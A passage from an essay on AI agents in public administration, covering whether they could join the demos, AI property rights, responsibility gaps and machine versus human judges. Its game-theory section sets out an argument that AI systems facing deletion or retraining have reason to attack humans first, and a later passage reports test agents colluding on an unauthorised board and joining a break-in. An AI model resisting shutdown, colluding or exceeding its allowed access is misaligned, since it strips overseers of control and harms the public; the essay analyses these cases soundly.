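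These conditions can be applied to a present-day AI agent that a benefits office uses to clear its backlog. Political decisions clearly affect the agent, since a law against automated rulings would end its work. It also has interests of a kind, because it has a goal that events can help or hinder. But viruses and trees have interests in the same thin sense, so anyone who admitted the agent for this reason would have to admit them too.

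Most defenders of the all-affected principle seem to mean psychological interests, which require some capacity for experience, such as the ability to feel pain. Nobody has shown that today's agents have this capacity. A stricter version of the principle counts only the interest in leading an autonomous life. The agent would fail this test too, because its plans serve a purpose the office gave it. But a small child would also fail, and it would be hard to accept that a child's interests deserve no political concern.

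The all-subjected principle includes in the demos everyone who is bound by its laws. To be bound by a law is to have a duty under it, and only legal persons can have legal duties. Laws regulate the agent, as they regulate dogs and lifts, but it is not a legal person. A legislature could make it one, as some legal systems have done for rivers. The agent would then qualify for the demos without any change in what it can do, which suggests that legal personhood is too weak a condition.

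A more demanding version also requires the ability to comply with the law. The agent, unlike a river, can read a statute and often follow it. A 2017 study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law found compliance difficult because legal rules conflict and are often vague. Language models handle vague text far better than earlier software did, so the agent probably meets this condition in part, even if it sometimes cites the wrong law, as the Nevada tool did in its trials.

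The most demanding version requires the agent to recognise the law as legitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that law claims authority. People who accept that claim obey because it is the law, while others obey because they fear a fine, and an observer may see no difference between them. Suppose an office's agent refuses to open a sealed file. If the office could make it open the file by changing a line in its instructions, the agent was probably following the office and not the law. An agent that kept refusing after such a change, and could explain why one order was lawful and another was not, would come closer to recognising the law as legitimate. Even then, it would be difficult to tell whether it was acting from conviction or because it had been trained to behave that way.

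A plausible theory needs both patiency and agency, because a machine could have one without the other. A machine that could suffer but not judge would be like an animal, in that people ought to consider its interests but it could not use a vote. The usual reason for giving a say to those bound by the law is to protect their freedom, and a machine that judged well but experienced nothing would have no interest in freedom. As far as anyone knows, the benefits agent lacks patiency, and it has at most partial political agency, so it has no good claim to a vote. This reasoning assumes that being human does not matter in itself, which someone who thinks only humans can act politically might reject.

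### Copies and votes

If a future agent met every condition, officials would still have to decide how many votes it had. Its operator could start 5,000 copies on the morning of an election and delete them that evening. If each copy had a vote, the copies would decide any close race in a town with 40,000 voters, and each vote would cost as much as running a program for a day.

Giving one vote to each model would prevent this, but it would force copies that had worked separately for years, and perhaps come to disagree, to share a ballot. Companies could also get round the rule by releasing slightly different models. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest another way of counting, though they do not claim to settle the question. On their account, if copies have identical goals and can coordinate, their actions are best described as those of one decision-maker. This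 is sensible for predicting what the copies will do but less suitable for elections, since human twins who agree about everything still have two votes. Officials would also have to inspect each copy's goals before letting it vote, and no democracy should want officials to inspect voters' goals.

Humans multiply too, but slowly, and their children often vote differently from them. "One person, one vote" works partly because nobody can manufacture voters on demand. A legislature could restore this condition by limiting the number of copies or reserving a fixed number of seats for AI. But humans would then be deciding in advance how much AI's votes could count, so AI systems would not be joining the demos as equals.

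The right to be heard is easier to extend to AI, because a thousand copies of an argument carry no more weight than one. But this is true only if officials judge arguments on their merits instead of counting letters, and Southern California's air-quality board may not have done so.

### Limited rights for the sake of human safety

Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue over harms done to them, as companies can, but not vote. Some lawmakers, by contrast, want to deny AI legal personhood altogether. Salib and Goldstein think these rights would make catastrophic conflict between AI and human beings less likely. Their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves anything.

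The argument concerns systems that can plan strategically, have some goals their owners don't share, and are strong enough to resist human control without being sure of winning. GPT-4 was too weak to count, since OpenAI could switch it off at once. Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. The owner often has good reason to do so, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. A system that could foresee this would have a reason to strike first.

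Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a two-player game in which "humans" and "AIs" each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack can simply mean shutting the system down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

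If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true of the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects the humans to destroy it if they can.

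An obvious remedy is to give AI a right not to be deleted. In the model, humans can then exploit the AI but not destroy it, and the law in effect transfers some of their gains to the AI. Salib and Goldstein first suppose a transfer of 1,500, which leaves an obedient, exploited AI with 1,500 and the humans with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would bring it 1,000, and the humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. This avoids war only as long as humans keep exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

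This peace is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 to obey, and the humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If the gain from a one-sided attack in the original game were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both sides. Even with enough to share, the AI would have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment would leave the humans worse off, and they could repeal the right later.

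Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a seller who values some goods at 1 and a buyer who values them at 6. At a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without a court, a buyer who receives the goods does better by keeping the money, and a seller who receives the money does better by keeping the goods. Each expects the other to cheat, so there is no sale, and each is left with 1. A court removes the temptation to cheat because, in the model, if only one side performs, a lawsuit leaves both with 2, which is less than the 3 each gets by keeping the bargain.

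The two sides cannot rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach might not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a long series of ordinary deals, in which humans might provide computing power and an AI might provide a cure for a cancer. Each deal makes peace more valuable, because an attack would end all future trade. Suppose trade were worth an extra 100 a year to each side. A side that attacked a peaceful partner would gain 2,000 at once (5,000 instead of 3,000) but lose 100 every year afterwards. If it did not discount the future, it would do better to keep the peace as long as it expected trade to last more than 20 years.

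In this illustration, however, mutual attack would still be an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it fights and, if it holds back, at best the gains from whatever little trade it has already done. Trade gives both sides a good reason to keep the peace if each expects the other to, but it may not be enough to create that expectation. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between countries makes war less likely. But the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein themselves cite the First World War as a possible case of a state attacking a rising rival before the rival became too strong. People might see AI as such a rival.

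The model's use of only two players also obscures important differences. "Humans" include both the company that would profit from replacing an AI system and the public that would suffer if the system fought back, and Salib and Goldstein recognise that the company has little reason to consider the public's risk. Gains from trade could be just as uneven. If AI systems sold their labour and a few firms bought it, workers who lost their jobs would bear the burden of a peace that mostly enriched others. They might then vote to take the systems' property away, and the systems would have to trust human courts to protect it.

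Peace also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because of comparative advantage. Even if AI did every job better than people, it could gain by concentrating on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. This shows that trade would be possible, but not that people would earn enough to live on, or that a much stronger AI would rather pay them than take what they had. Salib and Goldstein accept that systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from it. They also say that a ban on building dangerous AI might be wise if feasible, and that private-law rights would not prevent every conflict. They see these rights as the basis for later imposing legal duties on AI, because a fine can deter only a party that has property to lose.

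Owning property would also give AI a way into politics. A company can influence a legislature without a vote by paying lobbyists and financing campaigns. An AI system that could hold money and make contracts could hire a firm like CiviClick to fight a rule that limited its computing power, and it would then be contesting a binding decision on its own behalf.

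## The view that a named person must answer for every machine decision

An AI system that paid lobbyists to fight a rule would be hard to hold to account, since nobody could vote it out of office or make it apologise. One response is to insist that a human being answer for whatever a machine decides, regardless of what the machine is. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A decision that binds people is legitimate only if someone answers for it, by giving reasons to those it affects, accepting a penalty for deciding badly and making amends for any harm.
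2. Only persons can do these things.
3. A machine may therefore help to make binding decisions only if a person keeps authority over them.
4. People can hold someone to account only if they know who it is, and that person is more likely to take care if they know it too. Somebody must therefore name the person before the machine decides.

Voters and jurors seem to be exceptions, because they make decisions that bind other people without having to explain themselves. A defender of the view can reply that each of them holds a small share of power for a short time, whereas a benefits office decides thousands of cases every year.

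This view rests mainly on the claim that only persons can answer for a decision, but "person" can mean a human being or a legal person such as a company. A company can pay damages, so the argument does not yet show that the named person must be human. The case for naming a human is that shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, while the manager who approved the software may keep their job and bonus.

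### Religious and secular versions

The most prominent religious version comes from the Catholic Church. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (a papal letter on doctrine), Leo XIV (2026) writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not "bear responsibility for consequences". He is particularly worried about decisions on jobs, credit, public services and reputations. If an algorithm decides who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility for the judgement, he argues, the people it excludes will find it hard to object because the result looks neutral. Political responsibility then disappears, along with mercy, which he treats as a real political act.

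Leo XIV's practical remedy is to make responsibility clear at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a particular decision. Others must be able to identify who has to justify the decision, monitor it, challenge it if necessary and repair any harm. This makes several people responsible, not just one. He also argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. Someone who does not believe that God made human beings in his image could accept all of this. The theology would matter more if engineers built a machine that seemed to have a conscience, and the pope warns that statements about AI can quickly go out of date.

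Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, reaches a similar conclusion from a secular idea of dignity. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Someone facing life in prison, she argues, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it will mean for their life, endorses it and feels its weight. A judge who reads out a program's sentence has not given them such a decision, even if every expert would have chosen the same sentence. Most writers on responsibility ask whom to blame for a mistake, but Susienka describes a loss that occurs even when there is no mistake. She thinks people who delegate hard judgements also lose something, because making those judgements keeps them asking whether the law itself is right.

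Susienka concludes that people are entitled to have a human being decide some of the gravest cases, and she wants public debate to settle which ones. She explains well what a defendant may want from a judge, but she assumes that human officials provide it. A tired clerk who spends four minutes on a claimant's file gives the claimant very little recognition. Susienka allows that people whom biased courts have mistreated might prefer a machine, and that a society might accept the loss of a human decision to avoid long delays. Her argument is also narrower than the view that a named person must answer for every machine decision. It concerns grave decisions between people who already have duties to one another, such as doctors and patients, so it gives no reason to make a named person answer for the software that times traffic lights.

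Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, base their argument on the sociologist Max Weber's model of bureaucracy, in which officials follow rules and orders and in exchange carry little blame for decisions that comply with them. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to politicians, whom voters can remove. This works only if everyone in the chain responds to rewards and penalties. People do, because they have a lasting fear of losing their freedom, rank or income. An engineer can give software an aversion to penalties, but another engineer or an intruder can delete that aversion overnight. Floridi and Sanders have proposed censuring misbehaving software by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson regard these as ordinary security measures and see no point in calling them accountability, just as swatting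 a fly does not hold it responsible.

Salib and Goldstein, who want AI to own property partly so that courts can fine it, would disagree. A fine could deter any system that wants to keep its money, but only until somebody changes what the system wants. Schmitz and Bryson argue that even a system whose motives nobody could change would not belong in a government office, because officials can keep one another in check only if they are roughly equal in power. That may be a good reason not to give the system authority, but it does not show that the system could not answer for what it did.

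An organisation that treats software as responsible creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", where responsibility vanishes because it seems to rest with something that cannot bear it. They insist that people create these sinks by the way they design software and offices, and could avoid them by following three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with human beings.
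- Make sure that people can verify the output of the systems they use.
- Introduce AI only where the office can still carry out the law faithfully and provide long-term stability.

People can check a model's output without understanding how the model works. If a program marks the disputed points in two documents, an official can check the result by reading the documents. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be feasible as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. This is too optimistic when an agent has worked through a long file. A referee can see that the agent's ruling is well argued, but would have to read the whole file to find out whether the agent skipped an important document, and the agent was meant to save the referee that work.

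The rule about stability depends on differences among officials. Some question their instructions and a few report wrongdoing, which makes a civil service harder to misuse. If one model did the work of a thousand officials, a new government could redirect all that work with a single instruction. Naming a person to answer for the model would not restore those differences.

### The responsibility gap

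It may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone whose candle burns down the house is responsible because everybody knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles should not explode.

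A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records what the ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, then uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. His more ordinary example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker cannot treat each one as a defect. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is justly responsible for some of their actions.

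An expert could check every output. Matthias considers this for software that diagnoses lung cancer, but points out that its makers intended it for places without an expert. Such machines would be unnecessary if each one could have a qualified supervisor.

One part of his argument is out of date, since most language models stop learning before customers use them. But their behaviour is still hard to predict, because people can ask them for almost anything and agents meet new situations at every step.

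A better objection is that someone can knowingly choose to rely on an unpredictable process. Nevada's benefits agency cannot predict which of its tool's rulings will be wrong. But its contract allows errors in one ruling in ten, and the officials who agreed to that rate can explain why. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not rule out any particular error. He is right that it does not put anyone at fault for a particular error, but people can be answerable without being at fault. A minister can owe the public an explanation and owe a claimant compensation for a mistake that nobody could have prevented.

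Matthias has since said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule" (The Irish Times, 2023). On this view, some of the gap exists because powerful people avoid responsibility that they could fairly bear.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known solution to the gap comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but had no detailed account of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

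Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would behave differently if they were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and it had learned to detect snow. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits tool could fail in the same way if it refused claims with short statements because past fraudsters had written short ones, and an agency that only counted correct rulings might never notice.

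Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap because no one person understands both.

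The person does not have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make that check possible. This answers part of Matthias's argument by tracing responsibility to a time when someone still had control.

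Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say whose reasons a system should track. In a public office, the law, the agency's targets and a referee's sense of fairness can conflict, although the legislature's reasons are the obvious choice. They also accept that meaningful control does not make a system good. For example, a commander who deliberately uses a weapon in an unlawful attack may still have meaningful control over it.

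The answerability argument requires more than tracing, because the claimant also needs to know whom to ask. An engineer at a distant supplier could understand the system and accept responsibility for it without the claimant ever learning that the engineer existed.

### People who are named but powerless

An organisation can easily name someone who has no real say in the decision. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process "quasi-automated" if a machine in effect decides and a person only rubber-stamps the result. He cites the European Union's border agency, which says a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Some police officers at borders use software that searches booking records and social media for likely criminals. They are free in theory to ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because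 each search helps to test the software. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, but he found no framework for holding the developers liable. His evidence on the officers' behaviour is rather thin, since it comes partly from conversations with people who knew about the system.

European data-protection law places special limits on fully automated decisions, which gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process. Wagner warns that companies could try to escape the limits by adding someone who has barely any time to think.

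Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Several concern what the person has to work with, such as time, training, information and support for distressing work. Others concern whether the system assists the person or the person assists the system, and whether the person can overrule it and regularly does. Heavy liability is a warning sign, because the person may be there to bear it. Rare disagreement does not by itself show quasi-automation, since a reviewer who hardly ever overrules an accurate machine may be doing the job well. An agency could test this by occasionally including a draft decision it knows to be wrong and checking whether the reviewer overrules it.

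*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of its cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which newspapers blamed on human error. Operators had shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A pipe that clogged before the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

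Elish opens with a more recent case, the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

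The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified her as a bicycle in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The Volvo's own emergency brakes might have helped, but the test set-up disabled them and relied on the driver. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the car avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations. Uber also had earlier warnings, as its test cars had been in 37 other, mostly minor, crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous 18 months, according to IEEE Spectrum's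 *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was not entirely powerless, because a driver who was watching the road might well have braked. But Uber's design relied on her to stay alert while the car did nearly everything. Wagner cites research showing that drivers who have handed over control need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately. It was fair to hold her responsible for looking at her phone, but she was the only person a court punished, even though many other people's decisions had contributed to the death.

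Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When a large organisation causes harm, many people contribute, but each may have done or known too little to deserve blame for the result. Complex technology makes things worse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, because it is harder to reconstruct what happened. In a case like Nevada's, responsibility might divide as follows:

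| Who | What they decide | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's engineers | How the tool works and which errors to reduce | Knowledge of the claimant's case |
| The agency's director | Whether to use the tool and what error rate to accept | Time to read individual rulings |
| The referee | Whether to sign this ruling | Power to change the tool |
| Legislators | What the law requires and how much money the agency gets | Early news of errors |

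A claimant who received a wrong ruling could ask each person involved to answer for it, and each could truthfully reply that someone else had been better placed to prevent it.

### What naming a person has to include

To be more than a scapegoat, a named person must know the system's usual errors and the facts of the case, and have enough time to use that knowledge. They also need the power to refuse a result and stop the system without suffering for it at work. And they must explain the decision to the people it affects, not only to their superiors. If the person lacks the knowledge, time or power, whoever failed to provide it should answer for the decision instead.

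Nevada's referees do fairly well by this standard. They hear the claimant and have time to check a draft and rewrite it. The agency looks into each disagreement, which may help it find faults in the tool, but referees may also learn that disagreeing brings them extra trouble. A border guard with 12 seconds per case does not meet the standard, so the official who set that pace should answer for the guard's mistakes. Only evidence can show whether reviewers catch errors even under good conditions.

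This standard can't be met for every step of a long task, because nobody can knowingly approve 40,000 small choices. For an AI agent, it makes more sense to name two people. One signs each ruling and explains it to the claimant. The other answers for deploying the agent, including what it may do, which actions need permission, how often someone checks a sample of its steps, and when to shut it down.

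### Senior managers in British finance

British banks already have something like this second role. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. It works as follows:

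1. A regulator must approve a person before they take up a senior role.
2. The firm writes a statement of what that person is responsible for, and a map that shows how the responsibilities of all its senior managers fit together.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up whose area the breach falls in.
4. The regulator can fine or ban that manager if it shows that they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

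Parliament originally legislated for managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

One case comes close to automation. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed and supervised its supplier. It did not have to show that he had caused the faults or could have predicted each one.

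This approach avoids much of Matthias's problem because it judges managers by the care they took rather than by their control over each outcome. It also reduces the problem of many hands by dividing up responsibility before anything goes wrong. A bank could put one manager in charge of its AI agents, and if an agent broke a rule, the regulator would know whom to investigate. In 2022, British regulators asked firms whether AI needed its own senior role, and most respondents thought the existing arrangements were enough.

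The regime would be harder to apply elsewhere. A regulator can judge whether a manager took reasonable steps only if there is some agreement about good practice. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much testing is enough for an agent that may invent false identities to finish its task. If a manager followed every current standard and a disaster still happened, the regulator could not punish anyone. Agents may also deal with agents from other firms, but each firm's map of responsibilities covers only that firm.

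The regime also makes senior managers answer mainly to regulators, and it gave TSB's customers no right to an explanation from Abarca. A benefits agency that copied it would still need referees to explain rulings to claimants. The threat of a ban works in finance because senior managers need approval to do their jobs, but most people who set AI agents to work need no licence. The regime would therefore probably transfer best to organisations that already answer to a regulator or a legislature, such as hospitals and public agencies.

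### Liability in court

A court can make a company pay without naming anyone inside it, as a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website had told a passenger whose grandmother had just died that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page of the website said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

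Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

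The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal can settle liability without deciding whether a chatbot is an agent in any philosophical sense. It also shows that compensation does not ensure answerability, since the passenger got some money back but nobody at Air Canada had to explain why the chatbot was wrong.

California's suit against OpenAI concerns a much more serious event. In July 2026, agents in one of the company's cyber-security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. California sued on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the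 Los Angeles Times reported that month. METR's findings describe what the agents did and don't establish that OpenAI is legally at fault.

The dispute over foreseeability could bring Matthias's problem into court. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that 700 agents would cooperate in exactly this way. But negligence law usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and a company that tests whether agents can break into computers can foresee that they might break into the wrong one. A court that reasoned this way would close much of the responsibility gap for companies. It might not identify who at OpenAI had the knowledge and power to stop the test. A senior managers regime would have required the company to settle that before the test began.

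## The view that machines may rightly be given authority to decide

The person who answers for a decision need not be the one best able to make it. If software judged benefit appeals more accurately than referees, leaving the decisions to referees would deprive some claimants of money the law entitles them to. People who favour delegation think this loss is often too great. They argue that machines can be more accurate and consistent than officials, cheaper, and harder to bribe. Even if all of this is true, it may not give a machine the right to decide.

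### The bail study

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared an algorithm with New York City judges deciding whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or at home. This is a good test because the decision depends almost entirely on predicting what the defendant will do if released. The algorithm made that prediction from facts in the court record, such as the charge and earlier convictions.

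Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers can't assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the record, such as a gang tattoo. Kleinberg and his colleagues avoided much of this problem because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges were more lenient than others.

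Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The researchers know how all 900 behaved. They can let the algorithm choose the 100 riskiest of them for jail, then compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the strict judge released. They could not make this comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they had to simulate those defendants' outcomes under several assumptions.

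In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on AI and judges, that "crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses. An algorithm trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their lapses.

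A later analysis of the same data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing the judges only where they made such mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing them everywhere was better depended on how much jailing someone was willing to accept to prevent a crime.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from Dane County, Wisconsin, for a much simpler risk score based on age and criminal history. The paper estimates that the score on its own would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge. An agency therefore can't rely on the New York results to justify any tool it buys, and has to test that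 tool against its own officials.

Judges can also respond to things that no database contains. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should decide more individually when an algorithm does not have access to morally relevant information. This is a good reason to keep a judge who uses such information. But in one British experiment the paper discusses, a simple rule could predict most participants' bail decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that rule used only two factors.

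### Language models against federal judges

Officials apply law to facts as well as predict behaviour. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether a language model could apply law as well as a judge. They repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 American federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In the invented case, a car passenger had been severely injured, and a court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap.

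Klerman and Spamann told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, where courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. They told the others that they sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where the driver and the passenger both lived. They also varied the place of the accident and made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. These three variations produced eight versions of the case.

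Posner and Saran gave the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5, 25 times for each version, and then tried other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones perform better. Some of the evidence against machine judges is equally old. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy on a Polish qualifying exam for an appeal board when it could look up legal texts. But when models wrote rulings, their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. GPT-4.1 also did badly in the accident case, where GPT-5 made no mistakes.

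The comparison may still make GPT-5 look better than it is. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's law allowed only one answer, since it requires courts to weigh several connections between the case and each state. But that doubt doesn't excuse the judges in Wyoming, where the rule was clear. When the accident happened in Kansas and the passenger was the sympathetic party, only about a third of them followed the rule, though just a few judges saw each version of the case.

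Many of the judges' departures from the law may have had a purpose. The law required the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial. Posner and Saran therefore ask whether a machine that never departs from the law is a better judge or a worse one. Such a machine is probably better for a benefits office, because a claimant should not have to depend on a referee's personal view of the benefit rules. It is much less clear whether it would be better for a court that can change the law.

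Some public decisions cannot be checked against a legally correct answer. Child-welfare caseworkers, for instance, meet repeatedly with colleagues to work out what is happening in a family. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models did not replicate this process, although practitioners thought the models could help by extracting information from documents.

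### Consistency, cost and corruption

A claimant's result should not depend on which official decides the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the courts had assigned cases at random. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compared answers to legal questions across different models and wordings, and found that models' answers agree with each other much more than people's do.

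However, consistent decisions are only as good as the rule they follow. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 applied South Dakota's standard rather than Wyoming's rule every time, apparently because it defaulted to the law of the parties' home state regardless of its instructions. Inconsistent judges leave the loser some hope of a different result on appeal, but there would have been none if GPT-4.1 had heard both the case and the appeal.

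Speed matters because delay is itself an injustice to someone without an income, and Nevada's tool drafts rulings much faster than referees do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which reports an earlier experiment with a war-crimes case, describes the hope for cheap and tireless adjudicators with no careers to advance. In that experiment, GPT-4o's decisions did not depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, and neither had those of law students, but 31 federal judges had been more lenient to a sympathetic defendant.

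A machine also cannot take bribes, which is why the Albanian government put an AI "minister" in charge of public procurement in 2025. But someone who wants a contract can instead bribe the person who writes the software's instructions, and that one bribe could affect every tender in the country. Software makes petty corruption harder, but it protects against grand corruption only if outsiders can see who changed its instructions and why.

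### Raz's test for authority

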